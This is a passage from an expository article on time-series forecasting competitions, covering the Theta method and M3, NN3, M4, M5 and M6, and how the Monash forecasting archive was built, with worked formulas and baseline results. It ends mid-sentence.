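Makridakis and Hibon described M3 as "a final attempt by the authors to settle the accuracy issue". They returned to the design of the first competition and tripled the number of series. The International Institute of Forecasters distributes all 3,003 series and the forecasts of the 24 methods. To give the methods enough data, the organisers set minimum lengths of 14 observations for yearly series, 16 for quarterly, 48 for monthly and 60 for other series, according to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition*.

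Theta and the commercial program ForecastPro stood out, scoring 13.01% and 13.19% on sMAPE, the measure that Makridakis and Hibon favored. ForecastPro's exact algorithm is secret, but Hyndman reports that it chooses between exponential smoothing and an ARIMA model for each series, partly using a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters.

Theta looked complicated too. It begins by fitting a straight line $a+bt$ through the history, after any seasonal adjustment. It then creates a second series by doubling each value's distance from the line:

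$$z_t = 2y_t-(a+bt)$$

The method extends the straight line into the future, forecasts the second series by simple exponential smoothing, and averages the two forecasts.

For the history 100, 110, 105, 115, the fitted line rises by 4 per step and reaches 117.5 and 121.5 at the next two steps. The second series is 98.5, 114.5, 100.5, 116.5. Exponential smoothing with a weight of α = 0.5, starting from the first value, forecasts 110 for both steps. Theta's forecasts are the averages of the two, 113.75 and 115.75, which rise by 2 per step, half the slope of the line.

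In 2003 Hyndman and Baki Billah showed that this always happens. Let $s_t$ be the smoothed value of the second series, so that $s_t=\alpha z_t+(1-\alpha)s_{t-1}$, and let $m_t$ be the average of $s_t$ and the line at time $t$. Since $y_t$ is the average of $z_t$ and the line, it follows that

$$m_t=\alpha y_t+(1-\alpha)\left(m_{t-1}+\tfrac b2\right)\qquad \hat y_{n+h}=m_n+h\,\tfrac b2$$

This is simple exponential smoothing of the original series with a constant *drift* of $b/2$ added at each step. In the example, smoothing the original four values with a drift of 2 gives a final level of 111.75, and adding 2 and 4 to that level gives the same forecasts as before. The best method in M3 was therefore a small extension of simple exponential smoothing, one of the oldest forecasting methods. Halving the slope may help explain its success, because it guards against the excessive trends that the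 organisers of the first competition had noticed in some sophisticated methods.

### The four conclusions

Makridakis and Hibon's paper on M3 summed up the first competition in four conclusions:

- Statistically sophisticated methods are not necessarily more accurate than simple ones.
- The ranking of methods depends on the error measure.
- Averages of several methods' forecasts are more accurate, on average, than the forecasts of the individual methods.
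- The accuracy of the methods depends on the forecast horizon.

The 1982 paper also stressed that users should choose a method to suit the type of series, advice that this list omits. Makridakis and Hibon reported that M3 supported all four conclusions. Readers can check the first three against the scores below, which were recalculated from the original forecasts. The last three rows come from later software, whose developers could have known the test values.

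| Method | sMAPE (%) | MAPE (%) | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 12.76 | 17.42 | 1.39 |
| ForecastPro | 13.06 | 18.00 | 1.47 |
| ForecastX, another commercial program | 13.09 | 17.35 | 1.42 |
| ForecastPro restricted to ARIMA models | 13.72 | 19.13 | 1.54 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing (later) | 13.07 | 17.69 | 1.43 |
| Automatic ARIMA (later) | 13.57 | 18.72 | 1.45 |
| Average of the two later methods | 12.77 | 17.68 | 1.40 |

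The statement about sophisticated methods is easy to satisfy, because "not necessarily" requires only that some simple method did as well as the complex ones, and Theta did. But ForecastPro, which was not simple, came close behind Theta, so M3 does not support the stronger claim that simple methods are generally better. ForecastPro's sMAPE was 0.66 points lower when it could choose between exponential smoothing and ARIMA than when it had to use ARIMA. A complex procedure for choosing among methods seems to have helped more here than using the more general type of model.

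The choice of error measure changed the M3 rankings only slightly. ForecastX had the lowest MAPE and Theta the lowest sMAPE and MASE, while the ARIMA-only version of ForecastPro was clearly behind all three leaders on every measure. The first competition had a more extreme case, in which Carbone and Longini's method was among the best by mean squared error on all 1,001 series but among the worst on the subsample of 111. A few series with large values can dominate that measure.

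The first competition gave strong evidence for averaging forecasts. A simple average of six methods was more accurate overall than any of the six. It also beat a weighted average whose weights came from the methods' past errors, probably because weights estimated from a short history are unreliable. In the M3 data, averaging the two later methods gives a lower sMAPE than either alone, almost as low as Theta's. Priestley's condition for combining thus seems to hold in practice, since each model is inadequate in its own way and some of the errors cancel. But an average does not always beat every other method. M3's best method was about 4% more accurate than the standard combination of exponential smoothing methods.

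In the first competition, several types of exponential smoothing did well at horizons of one or two steps, while Lewandowski's method did best from the seventh step on. On yearly data, simple exponential smoothing fell further behind with each step because its flat forecast ignores the trend. An average over 18 steps hides such differences, and a user who needs next month's figure might choose a different method from someone who needs next year's.

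### Neural networks and NN3

M3's organisers had hoped to attract neural network entries but received only one, which did relatively poorly. Sven Crone therefore organised NN3, a competition that began in 2006 and used 111 monthly series from M3. Entrants submitted more than 60 algorithms. According to Hyndman, none outperformed the original M3 entrants. The best neural networks came close to the leading established methods but needed far more computation, and many did considerably worse than simple methods.

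Hyndman attributes this to the shortness of the series. The longest had 126 observations, too few to fit a good neural network to one series. The explanation is plausible, but NN3 could not test it because its series were as short as M3's. A test would have needed longer series or global models.

### What the collections left out

All the series in M and M3 contained only positive values. This allowed the organisers to calculate percentage errors, but it excluded temperatures below zero, profits that turn into losses, and products that sell nothing in some weeks. The longest series in the M-competition had 132 observations, enough for eleven years of monthly data. Neither competition included weekly, daily or hourly series, except possibly in M3's "other" group. About 86% of the series in M and 79% in M3 came from companies, industries, national economies or finance.

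Participants in M and M3 also had to forecast each series without outside information such as prices or planned promotions. Hyndman notes that many of the series were probably related, but the organisers did not say which. The competitions were therefore poor tests of methods that learn from related series or outside information. Short, noisy histories favour methods with few parameters, so the good results of simple methods may partly reflect the choice of data.

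Newbold raised a similar objection in 1983. According to MOFC's *M1 competition*, he opposed using a single competition to settle such a complex issue. Makridakis and colleagues had partly addressed sampling in 1982 by scoring Holt–Winters exponential smoothing on nine different subsamples of the 1,001 series. Its average rank varied little, but its mean squared error varied a great deal. They also compared Box–Jenkins with other methods on both the new series and those from 1979, and found similar results for most methods. These checks make it unlikely that the main findings depended on a few unusual series. But both collections consisted largely of short economic and business series, so the checks could not show how the methods would perform on, say, three years of hourly electricity demand.

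## The larger competitions M4, M5 and M6

Researchers used the 3,003 series of M3 as a standard test for almost 20 years. Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020) argue in *The M4 competition* that newer methods tended to overfit these series, because researchers sometimes chose a method's settings to score well on test values they already knew. After M3, Makridakis and his co-organisers ran three more competitions, each with new data and a different design.

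| | M4 | M5 | M6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held | January to May 2018 | March to June 2020 | February 2022 to February 2023 |
| Data | 100,000 series from many fields | 42,840 series of Walmart sales | 100 shares and investment funds |
| Outside information | None, and no dates | Prices, promotions, calendar | Anything participants could find |
| Forecast origins | One | One | Twelve |
| Test values | Hidden by the organisers | Hidden by the organisers | Still in the future |
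| Prize money | €27,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |

### M4: many fields, unlinked series

The organisers drew the M4 series at random from ForeDeCk, a database of about 900,000 series that the National Technical University of Athens had compiled from public sources. ForeDeCk is weighted towards business and economics, so the M4 sample was too. About 88% of the M4 series came from companies, industries, national economies or finance, a larger share than in M or M3.

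| Frequency | Series | Horizon | Shortest, median and longest history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 6 | 13, 29, 835 |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 8 | 16, 88, 866 |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 18 | 42, 202, 2,794 |
| Weekly | 359 | 13 | 80, 934, 2,597 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 14 | 93, 2,940, 9,919 |
| Hourly | 414 | 48 | 700, 960, 960 |

M4 added the high frequencies that M3 had lacked, but the longest hourly series covers only 40 days. The high frequencies also hardly affected the overall result, because every series had the same weight in the average and 95% of the series were yearly, quarterly or monthly.

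*M4 methods*, the competition's online repository, notes that participants did not get the starting dates of the series. The dates might have let them look up the hidden values in public sources, but without them participants could not account for holidays or recessions, or line up series that covered the same period. Still, one team noticed that some of the daily series were highly correlated, used this in its forecasts, and came second on daily data.

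Before the competition, Hyndman proposed that participants submit full probability distributions. Makridakis, in *M4 Forecasting Competition*, replied that this would exclude more than 95% of methods. He encouraged participants to submit 95% prediction intervals instead, and added a prize for the best ones. At first he did not require source code, because that would deter anyone who planned to use their method on the stock market. The organisers later decided that most competitors would have to post their code on GitHub, according to *M4 Forecasting Competition update* (2017). The organisers were able to reproduce most of the entries.

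A good prediction interval is narrow but still contains the actual value. If the interval runs from $L_t$ to $U_t$, its average score over the horizon is

$$\frac1h\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h}\Bigl[(U_t-L_t)+40\max(L_t-y_t,0)+40\max(y_t-U_t,0)\Bigr]$$

The factor 40 is 2 divided by 0.05, the share of values that should fall outside the interval. An interval from 90 to 130 scores 40 if the actual value is 120. If the actual value is 133, the same interval scores 40 + 40 × 3 = 160, and a wider interval from 80 to 140 would have scored better, at 60. M4 divided this score by the series' historical error, as MASE does. Hyndman called the scaled version rather ad hoc, with unknown properties. Only 20 of the 49 valid entries included intervals.

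### Smyl's hybrid and FFORMA

Slawek Smyl, a data scientist at Uber, won with a method that combines exponential smoothing with a recurrent neural network, which reads a series step by step and carries a memory forward. Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, describes a system that trains the two parts together. For a monthly series, the exponential smoothing part tracks a level $l_t$ and a seasonal factor $s_t$ for each month:

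$$l_t=\alpha\frac{y_t}{s_t}+(1-\alpha)\,l_{t-1}\qquad s_{t+12}=\gamma\frac{y_t}{l_t}+(1-\gamma)\,s_t$$

The method then divides the recent values by the level and the seasonal factors. This removes the unit and the seasonal pattern, so that sales in dollars and production in tonnes both become numbers close to 1. The network takes these numbers as input and produces a ratio $r_k$ for each future step $k$, which states how far the series will rise or fall from its current level. Finally, the method puts the level and the seasonal pattern back:

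$$\hat y_{n+k}=l_n\times s_{n+k}\times r_k$$

Suppose a shop's sales have a level of 200 and a December factor of 1.5, and the network predicts growth of 2% by December. The forecast is 200 × 1.5 × 1.02 = 306.

The method is partly local, because each series has its own smoothing weights $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ and its own seasonal factors, and partly global, because all series of the same frequency share the network. The shared network can learn from thousands of series how trends usually continue, whereas ordinary exponential smoothing extends each trend by a fixed formula.

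The runner-up, FFORMA, came from researchers at the University of A Coruña and Monash University. It learns how to average the forecasts of standard methods. Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2020) describe two phases in *FFORMA*. In the first, the system holds out the end of each training series, forecasts it with every method in a pool, and records the errors. It also calculates features of the series, such as the strength of its trend and seasonality. Gradient-boosted trees then learn to turn these features into weights that minimize the error of the weighted average. In the second phase, the system calculates the features of a new series, and the trees use them to weight the methods' forecasts.

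The trees give each method a score, and the weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. If three methods have scores of 1, 0 and 0, their weights are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. If they forecast 120, 110 and 100, the combined forecast is about 114. Because FFORMA combines the methods, misjudging which one is best for a series harms the forecast less than it would if the system picked a single method.

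### What the M4 results showed

Smyl's sMAPE was almost 10% lower than that of Comb, the organisers' benchmark, which averages three forms of exponential smoothing. The winner of M3 had beaten the same benchmark by 4%. With 100,000 series, Smyl's improvement over Comb was very unlikely to be luck, but his lead over the other top entries was less certain. Petropoulos and Makridakis list five methods whose average ranks did not differ significantly: Smyl's, FFORMA and three other combinations.

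Combinations made up 12 of the 17 most accurate methods, and most of them averaged statistical methods. One entry took the median of four statistical models' forecasts. Makridakis and colleagues describe its accuracy as similar to that of the two leaders, so a simple median provided much of the benefit of the complex methods. After the competition, Petropoulos took the median of the six best entries' forecasts. This combination had a significantly better average rank than any single entry, but by the competition's own error measures it was only about as good as those six.

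The six pure machine learning entries in M4 did poorly. University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions* reports that none beat Comb and only one beat Naive 2. But six entries are too few to judge a family of methods, and the two best methods also relied on machine learning. Both learned from many series at once, and both produced prediction intervals that contained close to 95% of the actual values, while earlier methods had considerably underestimated the uncertainty.

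Rankings differed by data frequency. ForecastPro, one of the leaders in M3, came first on weekly data after its developers reviewed doubtful forecasts by hand. On hourly data, the winner averaged a simple autoregressive model, which predicts from recent values, with an estimate of growth that fades over time.

### M5: linked series from one retailer

Commentators on M4 had asked for related series, more high-frequency data and outside information. Walmart supplied all three for M5. The data covered daily sales of 3,049 products in ten stores in California, Texas and Wisconsin, from January 2011 to June 2016. There are 30,490 series for individual products in individual stores. The other 12,350 series are sums of these, such as sales of one product in all stores, of one department in one store, or of all products in all ten stores.

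Participants also received each product's weekly price in each store and a calendar of sporting, cultural, national and religious events. Another variable marked the days when stores in each state accepted SNAP benefits, federal food aid for people on low incomes. The organisers treated these days as promotions.

The competition had two tracks. In the accuracy track, teams submitted one number per day for each of the 30,490 bottom-level series, and the organisers summed these to get the forecasts for the higher levels. In the uncertainty track, teams submitted nine quantiles, from 0.005 to 0.995, for all 42,840 series. They had to forecast the higher levels separately because quantiles cannot be summed in the same way. The 0.975 quantile of a store's total sales is normally well below the sum of its products' 0.975 quantiles, since the products rarely all have an exceptional day at once.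 Russ Wolfinger and David Lander submitted the top entry in this track.

M5 ran on Kaggle, a website for data science contests, and its accuracy track attracted 5,507 teams. Until the end of May 2020, a public leaderboard showed how well each team had forecast a hidden 28-day period. The organisers then released the actual values for that period, and the teams forecast the next 28 days without feedback.

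### The gradient-boosted trees that won M5

YeonJun Im, an undergraduate in South Korea, won the accuracy track with LightGBM, a fast program for gradient-boosted trees. Im trained one model for each of the 10 stores, one for each of the 30 combinations of store and category, and one for each of the 70 combinations of store and department. Each model had two versions, which made 220 models in all. One version forecasts a day at a time and uses its earlier forecasts as inputs for later days, while the other doesn't use its own forecasts as inputs. Each series is covered by one model of each of the three kinds, in both versions, and Im took the plain average of those six forecasts.

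The inputs included past sales, prices, promotions and events. The training objective assumed a Tweedie distribution, which allows for many zeros and a long tail of high values. To choose the final combination, Im tested the models on the last four 28-day periods of the available data and compared both the average and the variability of their errors. The models that reused their own forecasts were more accurate on average but less stable, so Im kept both kinds.

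The other prize-winners shared much of this approach:

- Matthias Anderer, in second place, trained LightGBM on calendar and price data without past sales. He then scaled the forecasts up or down to agree with those of a neural network for the five highest levels.
- Yunho Jeon and Sihyeon Seong came third with an average of 43 neural networks.
- Masanori Miyahara came fourth with 40 LightGBM models, one for each store and week of the horizon.
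- Alan Lahoud came fifth with one LightGBM model for each of the seven departments.

The best of the 24 benchmarks forecast every bottom-level series by exponential smoothing and added up the results. Im's error was 22.4% lower. Only 415 teams, or 7.5%, beat this benchmark, while about 36% beat the seasonal naive forecast and 48% beat the naive forecast. These shares partly reflect a lack of effort, because most teams made only one submission and 2,939 teams submitted nothing after the leaderboard closed. Many teams also picked the wrong entry. If each team had chosen its best submission, 672 would have beaten the exponential smoothing benchmark. Misleading validation scores probably explain much of the difference.

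### Where the improvement came from

The winner's advantage was mostly in forecasts of aggregated sales. The table compares the winner's errors on M5's weighted measure with those of the exponential smoothing benchmark and Croston's method at five of the 12 levels. Croston's method is a standard method for intermittent series that separately forecasts the size of sales and the gaps between them. The benchmark's scores are calculated from the percentages that Makridakis and colleagues report.

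| Level | Series | Croston | Exponential smoothing | Winner | Winner's improvement on exponential smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sales | 1 | 0.900 | 0.426 | 0.199 | 53% |
| Store | 10 | 0.923 | 0.581 | 0.400 | 31% |
| Department in one store | 70 | 0.983 | 0.728 | 0.573 | 21% |
| Product in all stores | 3,049 | 1.083 | 1.013 | 0.966 | 5% |
| Product in one store | 30,490 | 0.926 | 0.915 | 0.884 | 3% |
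| Average of all 12 levels | 42,840 | 0.957 | 0.671 | 0.520 | 22% |

The nine levels above single products contain only 154 series, but they determine three-quarters of the score because each level has the same weight. A retailer could gain a lot from the winning method when planning staff or deliveries for a whole store, but would gain about 3%, at least by this measure, when deciding how many units of a slow-selling product to put on a shelf.

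Teams that aimed at the weighted score did not necessarily forecast most series well. In M4, the five most accurate methods also had the five best average ranks. In M5, the organisers also ranked the top 50 teams and the benchmark on every series, with equal weight for each. Im came 13th in this ranking and Anderer 47th, while the team that had placed eighth overall came first.

Machine learning methods won M5 after doing poorly in M4, but too many things changed between the two competitions to tell exactly why. The M5 series were related, covered the same dates and came with outside information, and far more machine learning specialists took part. Adding promotions and events to a version of exponential smoothing reduced its error by 5.7% overall and by 25.5% for total sales, but slightly increased it for single products in single stores. Allowing for seasonality mattered more. Exponential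 smoothing methods that did so had errors 25 to 30% lower than Croston's method, which does not. Makridakis and colleagues think the rest of the winner's advantage probably came from learning across series and from the flexibility of the decision trees. Separating the causes would require running the same methods with and without each one.

Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues (2022), in *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions’ winners*, asked forecasting experts why machine learning had won and why every M-competition had a different winner. The most common theme in the answers to both questions was the dataset, though only 17 of the 73 experts they approached completed the survey. Some of the experts they interviewed also thought that luck had helped Im to win. Luck could plausibly have affected the exact order of the leaders, since the teams in third, fourth and fifth place all scored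 0.536 and the test covered only four weeks in May and June 2016. Makridakis and colleagues later called the single test period a drawback. However, luck is a poor explanation for the success of the approach, because nearly all of the top 50 teams that described their methods had used LightGBM in a similar way.

M5 tested a realistic business problem, but only for one company. Theodorou, Wang and colleagues (2021) compared features of the M5 series with those of two other grocery retailers, Corporación Favorita and a large Greek supermarket chain, and found only small differences. This makes M5's findings more likely to apply to other grocers, but the evidence is indirect because the study compared the data and not the ranking of methods.

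### M6: forecasts of a future nobody knew

M4 and M5 tested participants on values that already existed, whereas M6, like M2, avoided any risk of a leak by asking for forecasts of future values. The organisers chose 100 assets, 50 shares from the S&P 500 index of large American companies and 50 exchange-traded funds, and supplied no data. After a trial month, participants submitted forecasts and investment decisions every four weeks for 12 rounds. They could use any information and change their methods during the competition.

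The organisers wanted evidence on the efficient market hypothesis, according to which share prices already reflect all available information, so nobody can consistently beat the market. They therefore asked how each asset would perform relative to the others. Participants gave the probabilities that its return over the next four weeks would be in the lowest fifth of the 100 assets, the second-lowest fifth, and so on. The score for one asset was the ranked probability score:

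$$\text{RPS}=\frac15\sum_{k=1}^{5}(P_k-O_k)^2$$

Here $P_k$ is the forecast probability that the asset finishes in one of the lowest $k$ fifths, and $O_k$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The score is a version of CRPS for ordered categories. Someone who is certain that an asset will finish in the top fifth scores 0 if it does and 0.8 if it finishes in the bottom fifth.

The naive benchmark gives each fifth a probability of 20%. It scores 0.24 for assets that finish in the top or bottom fifth, 0.12 for those in the fifths next to them, and 0.08 for those in the middle. Each fifth always contains 20 assets, so the benchmark averages 0.16 in every round. A participant who picked assets for the top fifth with full confidence but no real knowledge would average a worse score of 0.40 on them. The benchmark is therefore hard to beat for anyone who overestimates their knowledge.

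For the investment part, participants decided how to divide their money among the assets, and the organisers scored the returns relative to the risk. *The M6 forecasting competition* (2025), published in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, reports that participants had trouble forecasting relative performance and that consistently outperforming the market was very difficult. It also found only a limited connection between participants' forecasts and their investments. Exchanging information, pooling participants' forecasts and using models of risk to turn predictions into investments all added value.

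The connection may be weak partly because the two tasks depend on different knowledge. A volatile share is more likely than a steady bond fund to finish in the top or bottom fifth. A forecaster who knows this can beat the benchmark without knowing whether the share will rise or fall, but an investor needs to know the direction to profit from it. M6 could reveal such differences because it scored decisions as well as forecasts. None of the 17 earlier competitions that Makridakis and colleagues reviewed had scored both.

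Twelve rounds also make it easier to distinguish skill from luck than the single test period of M5. But they all fell within one year, which the International Institute of Forecasters acknowledged was too short to account properly for rare, extreme market movements. Participants did not risk their own money, so they may have taken chances that a real investor would avoid. A live contest also requires a year of effort, which tends to make more participants drop out. Most importantly, M6 covered a field in which traders remove any easily predictable pattern by acting on it. Failure to beat a naive forecast there is little evidence of how methods would perform on electricity demand, which does not change because someone has predicted it well.

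### Contests made of several challenges

In 2021, before M6 began, Makridakis and colleagues argued that no single contest could test everything a forecaster needs to do. They proposed a forecasting "athlon", modelled on the pentathlon, with a winner for each challenge and an overall winner. The challenges could include single series without outside information, multivariate series, series with covariates such as prices or weather, intermittent series, product life cycles, and long-range forecasts in uncertain markets. Another version would cover one manufacturer's forecasting needs, from inventory and work schedules to budgets, cash flow and staffing. M6 was a small step in this direction, with separate prizes for forecasting, investment and the two combined.

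The proposal would reduce the main weakness of M5 and M6, because a method that suits only grocery sales or only shares could not win every challenge. It would also show results that M4's overall average hid, such as the success of a simple method on hourly data. An overall winner would still depend on how the organisers weighted the challenges, so the separate results would probably be more useful to someone with a particular problem. Entering five or six challenges would take more work, which could favor large teams.

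Makridakis and colleagues suggest that participants could submit code instead of forecasts. The organisers would then run each program from many forecast origins, and participants might revise their code every few months. This would provide several test periods without requiring new submissions each week. The organisers could also limit computing time and check whether a complex method justifies the computing time it uses. However, requiring code would exclude human judgment and discourage companies that keep their methods secret, a concern that had already made Makridakis hesitate to demand code for M4.

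Participants at the M6 conference in New York in November 2023 discussed an "upcoming M7 Competition", according to the University of Nicosia's *M conference series*. As of December 2026, the organisers do not appear to have announced its design or held it.

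## How the Monash archive was built

The Monash archive is a free online collection of forecasting datasets. Researchers at Monash University in Australia released it in 2021 with a colleague at the University of Sydney. Unlike the M-competitions, it has no deadline, prizes or winner.

### Datasets made of related series

Smyl's winning method in M4 and most of the leading entries in M5 were global models, which learn from many series at once. Such models usually work best on related series, but Godahewa and colleagues knew of no comprehensive archive with sets of related series. They attribute this gap to a decades-old practice of treating each series as its own dataset, studied and modelled in isolation. The collections that grew out of this practice, including M3, M4 and ForeDeCk, contain mostly unrelated series.

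A dataset in the Monash archive is normally a set of series from similar sources, and each series is one example. One dataset contains half-hourly electricity readings from 5,560 London households. The shortest series covers only six days, so a good forecast for that household depends on what a global model learns from the other households.

Godahewa and colleagues acknowledge one notable exception to their argument, which is Smyl's win on M4, whose series are mostly unrelated. A global model can therefore do well on collections like M4, but its results there are a poor guide to how much it would gain from related series.

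Some datasets in the archive do not fit its own principle. These include the data from M1 (the first M-competition), M3 and M4, and the 72 series from the 2016 CIF competition, of which 24 come from banking and 48 are artificial. The archive also includes FRED-MD, whose 107 series all describe the American economy but measure many different things.

### Sources and versions

The first version of the archive had 26 primary datasets, of which 20 were sets of series and six were very long single series. Godahewa and colleagues added the single series because large amounts of data can make machine learning practical, and they knew of no good benchmark for long series.

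Most of the data already existed elsewhere. Eight datasets came from competitions, and three (solar power, electricity and road traffic) came from a 2017 paper on neural networks. Six came from packages for the statistical language R, including the hospital and car-parts data. The London electricity readings came from Kaggle, and the COVID-19 death counts came from Johns Hopkins University. The other seven came from specialised sources, such as the Federal Reserve, the City of Melbourne and the operator of Australia's electricity market.

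| Dataset | Field | What each series records | Frequency | Series | Values per series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London smart meters | Energy | One household's electricity use | Half-hourly | 5,560 | 288 to 39,648 |
| NN5 | Banking | Withdrawals from one cash machine | Daily | 111 | 791 |
| San Francisco traffic | Transport | Road occupancy at one sensor | Hourly | 862 | 17,544 |
| Hospital | Health | Patients linked to one medical product | Monthly | 767 | 84 |
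| Dominick | Sales | Profit on one product at a retailer | Weekly | 115,704 | 28 to 393 |
| Web Traffic | Web | Visits to one Wikipedia page | Daily | 145,063 | 803 |
| FRED-MD | Economics | One economic indicator | Monthly | 107 | 728 |

Web Traffic, Dominick and M4 together contain about 95% of the series in the archive's first version. An average over all series would mostly reflect those three, so the archive reports results separately for each dataset.

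The 26 primary datasets became 50 files. Nine of them come in more than one frequency, with a separate file for each, which adds 17 files. Seven have missing values, and each has an extra copy with the gaps filled. For M1, M3, M4 and the tourism data, the files for different frequencies contain different series. For the other five, including NN5 and San Francisco traffic, the second file contains weekly aggregates of the same data, so good results on hourly and weekly traffic are not independent.

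Some of the original sources are still growing. Melbourne adds new pedestrian counts every month, and Johns Hopkins was updating its COVID-19 figures daily. The archive stores fixed copies, with the pedestrian counts ending on 30 April 2020 and the COVID-19 figures on 20 August 2020, so researchers who use the same file years apart get the same data.

The version that Godahewa and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference later in 2021 had 25 sets of series. One addition, half-hourly electricity demand in five Australian states from 2002 to 2015, replaced a single series for Victoria that covered only 2014. Other additions include Bitcoin data, ride-hailing data and 32,072 series of temperature and rainfall. The *Dataset Card for Monash Time Series Forecasting Repository* on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, lists the latest total as 30 datasets in 58 versions. The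 list that Kim and colleagues compiled has 25 sets of series and five long single series, which explains the difference between 25 and 30.

### The file format

The archive stores its data in plain text files with the ending .tsf, a format that its creators adapted from the one used by the machine learning program Weka. A small invented file for two cash machines would look like this:

```
@relation cash_machines
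@attribute series_name string
@attribute town string
@attribute start_timestamp date
@frequency daily
@horizon 7
@missing true
@equallength false
@data
T1:Leeds:2024-01-01 00-00-00:130,145,?,210,260
T2:York:2024-01-03 00-00-00:90,85,120
```

The lines above the data describe the whole dataset, including its frequency and suggested horizon. The lines that begin with "@attribute" name the facts that each row gives about its own series, here a name, a town and a start date. Each row lists these facts and then the series' values, with a question mark for each missing value. Rows can have different lengths, which the Weka format did not allow. Each series needs only a start date, because a program can work out the other dates from it and the frequency.

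Users can add any attributes they like, such as a product category or a position in a hierarchy, but a program that reads the file may depend on attributes having certain names and meanings. For example, Hyndman (2022) reports in *Monash time series forecasting repository* that the yearly, quarterly and monthly M3 files store full dates, so his R package reads all three as daily data and the user has to convert them.

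The M3 files also join the competition's training data to its test data, so the shortest yearly series has 20 values in the archive, while M3's participants had 14 and forecast the next six. Researchers have to remove the test values before they fit a model, or they will test it on values it was trained on.

### How the archive fills gaps

Many forecasting programs cannot handle missing values, so the archive's creators filled the gaps in seven datasets. They chose a rule for each:

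| Rule | Datasets | What it can distort |
|---|---|---|
| Replace with zero | Web Traffic, wind farms, car parts | A failed recording looks like a real zero |
| Repeat the last value | London smart meters, sunspots | A gap becomes a flat line without daily or other cycles |
| Zero at the start of a series, last value afterwards | KDD Cup air quality | Pollution appears to begin at zero |
| Median for the same weekday | NN5 | The series looks more regular than it was |

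Zero is a sensible guess for a spare part with no recorded sales, but a riskier one for wind farm output, which is recorded every minute. Some of the wind farm series have gaps of more than seven days, so the filled version contains runs of more than 10,000 zeros, which a model cannot distinguish from a long calm or a shutdown. In the weekly version of Web Traffic, a week with several missing days can look like a week with few visitors, because the archive's creators filled the daily gaps before they calculated the weekly figures.

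Filling gaps by repeating the last value suits quantities that change slowly, but household electricity use can change quickly. If a meter stops recording at seven in the evening and starts again at seven in the morning, the filled series shows the evening's consumption continuing all night.

The rule for NN5 keeps the weekly pattern but removes any other effect on the missing day, such as that of a holiday. It also uses data from the forecast period, because each median is computed from the whole series. The series contains 113 of each weekday, and eight of those fall in the 56 days that methods have to forecast. The effect on the median is probably tiny, but a strict test would use only values from before the forecast origin.

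Filling gaps can also change the error measure. Suppose the history of a non-seasonal series is 0.4, 0.6, three missing values and 0.5. The average absolute change from one step to the next is 0.26 if the gap is filled with zeros, but 0.06 if the last value is repeated. MASE divides by this average, so the same forecast scores more than four times as high when the last value is repeated. If a gap falls in the test period, the forecast is compared with a filled-in value.

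The archive keeps the original version of each of these datasets, so researchers can fill the gaps in their own way or use a method that can handle missing values. They then need to report which version they used.

### The baseline results

Godahewa and colleagues ran seven standard methods to provide scores that new methods could be compared with. Four are automatic exponential smoothing (which chooses whether to include trend and seasonality), simple exponential smoothing, ARIMA and Theta. Two others, TBATS and a version of ARIMA with added seasonal waves, can handle several seasonal cycles at once, such as the daily and weekly cycles in hourly data. They replaced automatic exponential smoothing and ordinary ARIMA on weekly, hourly and other high-frequency data.

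The seventh method, pooled regression, was the only global one. It predicts the next value from past values with a linear formula that has the same coefficients for every series in the dataset. The number of past values was usually 1.25 times the length of the season. For hourly data this normally meant a little over a week, but for the traffic and electricity data, memory limits reduced it to about a day.

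Each method forecast from a single origin. For competition data, the horizon was the same as in the competition. For most other datasets, it was 12 months for monthly data, eight weeks for weekly data, 30 days for daily data and one week for hourly data. The table gives the mean MASE on eight of the 20 datasets for which the first version printed results. Lower values are better, and a dash means the method was not run.

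| Dataset | Simple exp. smoothing | Theta | Automatic exp. smoothing | ARIMA | TBATS | Pooled regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 Yearly | 3.167 | **2.774** | 2.860 | 3.417 | – | 3.223 |
| M4 Monthly | 1.150 | 0.970 | **0.948** | 0.962 | – | 1.080 |
| Hospital | 0.813 | **0.761** | 0.765 | 0.787 | – | 0.782 |
| NN5 Daily | 1.521 | 0.885 | **0.865** | 1.013 | – | 1.263 |
| Car parts | 0.897 | 0.914 | 0.925 | 0.926 | – | **0.755** |
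| Traffic Hourly | 1.922 | 1.922 | – | – | 2.482 | **1.281** |
| Electricity Hourly | 4.544 | 4.545 | – | – | 3.690 | **2.912** |
| M4 Hourly | 11.607 | 11.524 | – | – | 2.663 | **1.662** |

Theta had the lowest mean MASE on seven of the 20 datasets, pooled regression and automatic exponential smoothing on six each, and ARIMA on one. Theta beat automatic exponential smoothing on nine of the 15 datasets where both ran, and ARIMA on ten. These scores do not support Godahewa and colleagues' own statements that Theta was the second-worst method overall on every error measure, and that exponential smoothing and ARIMA both outperformed it. Theta did do badly on hourly data. Its M4 Hourly score alone makes up more than a quarter of the sum of its 20 scores, so a simple average over datasets would make it look much worse than a count of wins.

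On the M4 Hourly data, pooled regression had a mean MASE of 1.66 and Theta had 11.5. On M3 Yearly, Theta did better, with 2.77 against 3.22. The hourly series have strong cycles and at least 748 values each, so one formula fitted to all of them can capture the shape of a typical day. The yearly series have between 20 and 47 values and little in common. Theta's forecasts also seem to have left out the hourly cycles, since its scores on traffic and electricity are almost identical to those of simple exponential smoothing, which forecasts a flat line.

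A few extreme series exaggerate the gap in mean MASE between Theta and pooled regression on M4 Hourly. The median MASE was 3.69 for Theta and 1.01 for pooled regression, which is still a large difference but much smaller than the difference in means. On Electricity Hourly, pooled regression had the lower mean, but TBATS had the lower median, 2.30 against 2.88.

The size of pooled regression's lead on car parts also depends on the measure. Its mean MASE was 16% lower than the next-best method's, but its mean RMSE was only about 6% lower. RMSE is probably the better guide here, because most car parts sell nothing in most months, and on such data MASE favors forecasts close to zero because it uses absolute errors.

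Zeros caused trouble for sMAPE as well. Godahewa and colleagues therefore added a variant, proposed by a researcher named Suilin in 2017, that stops the divisor from getting too small:

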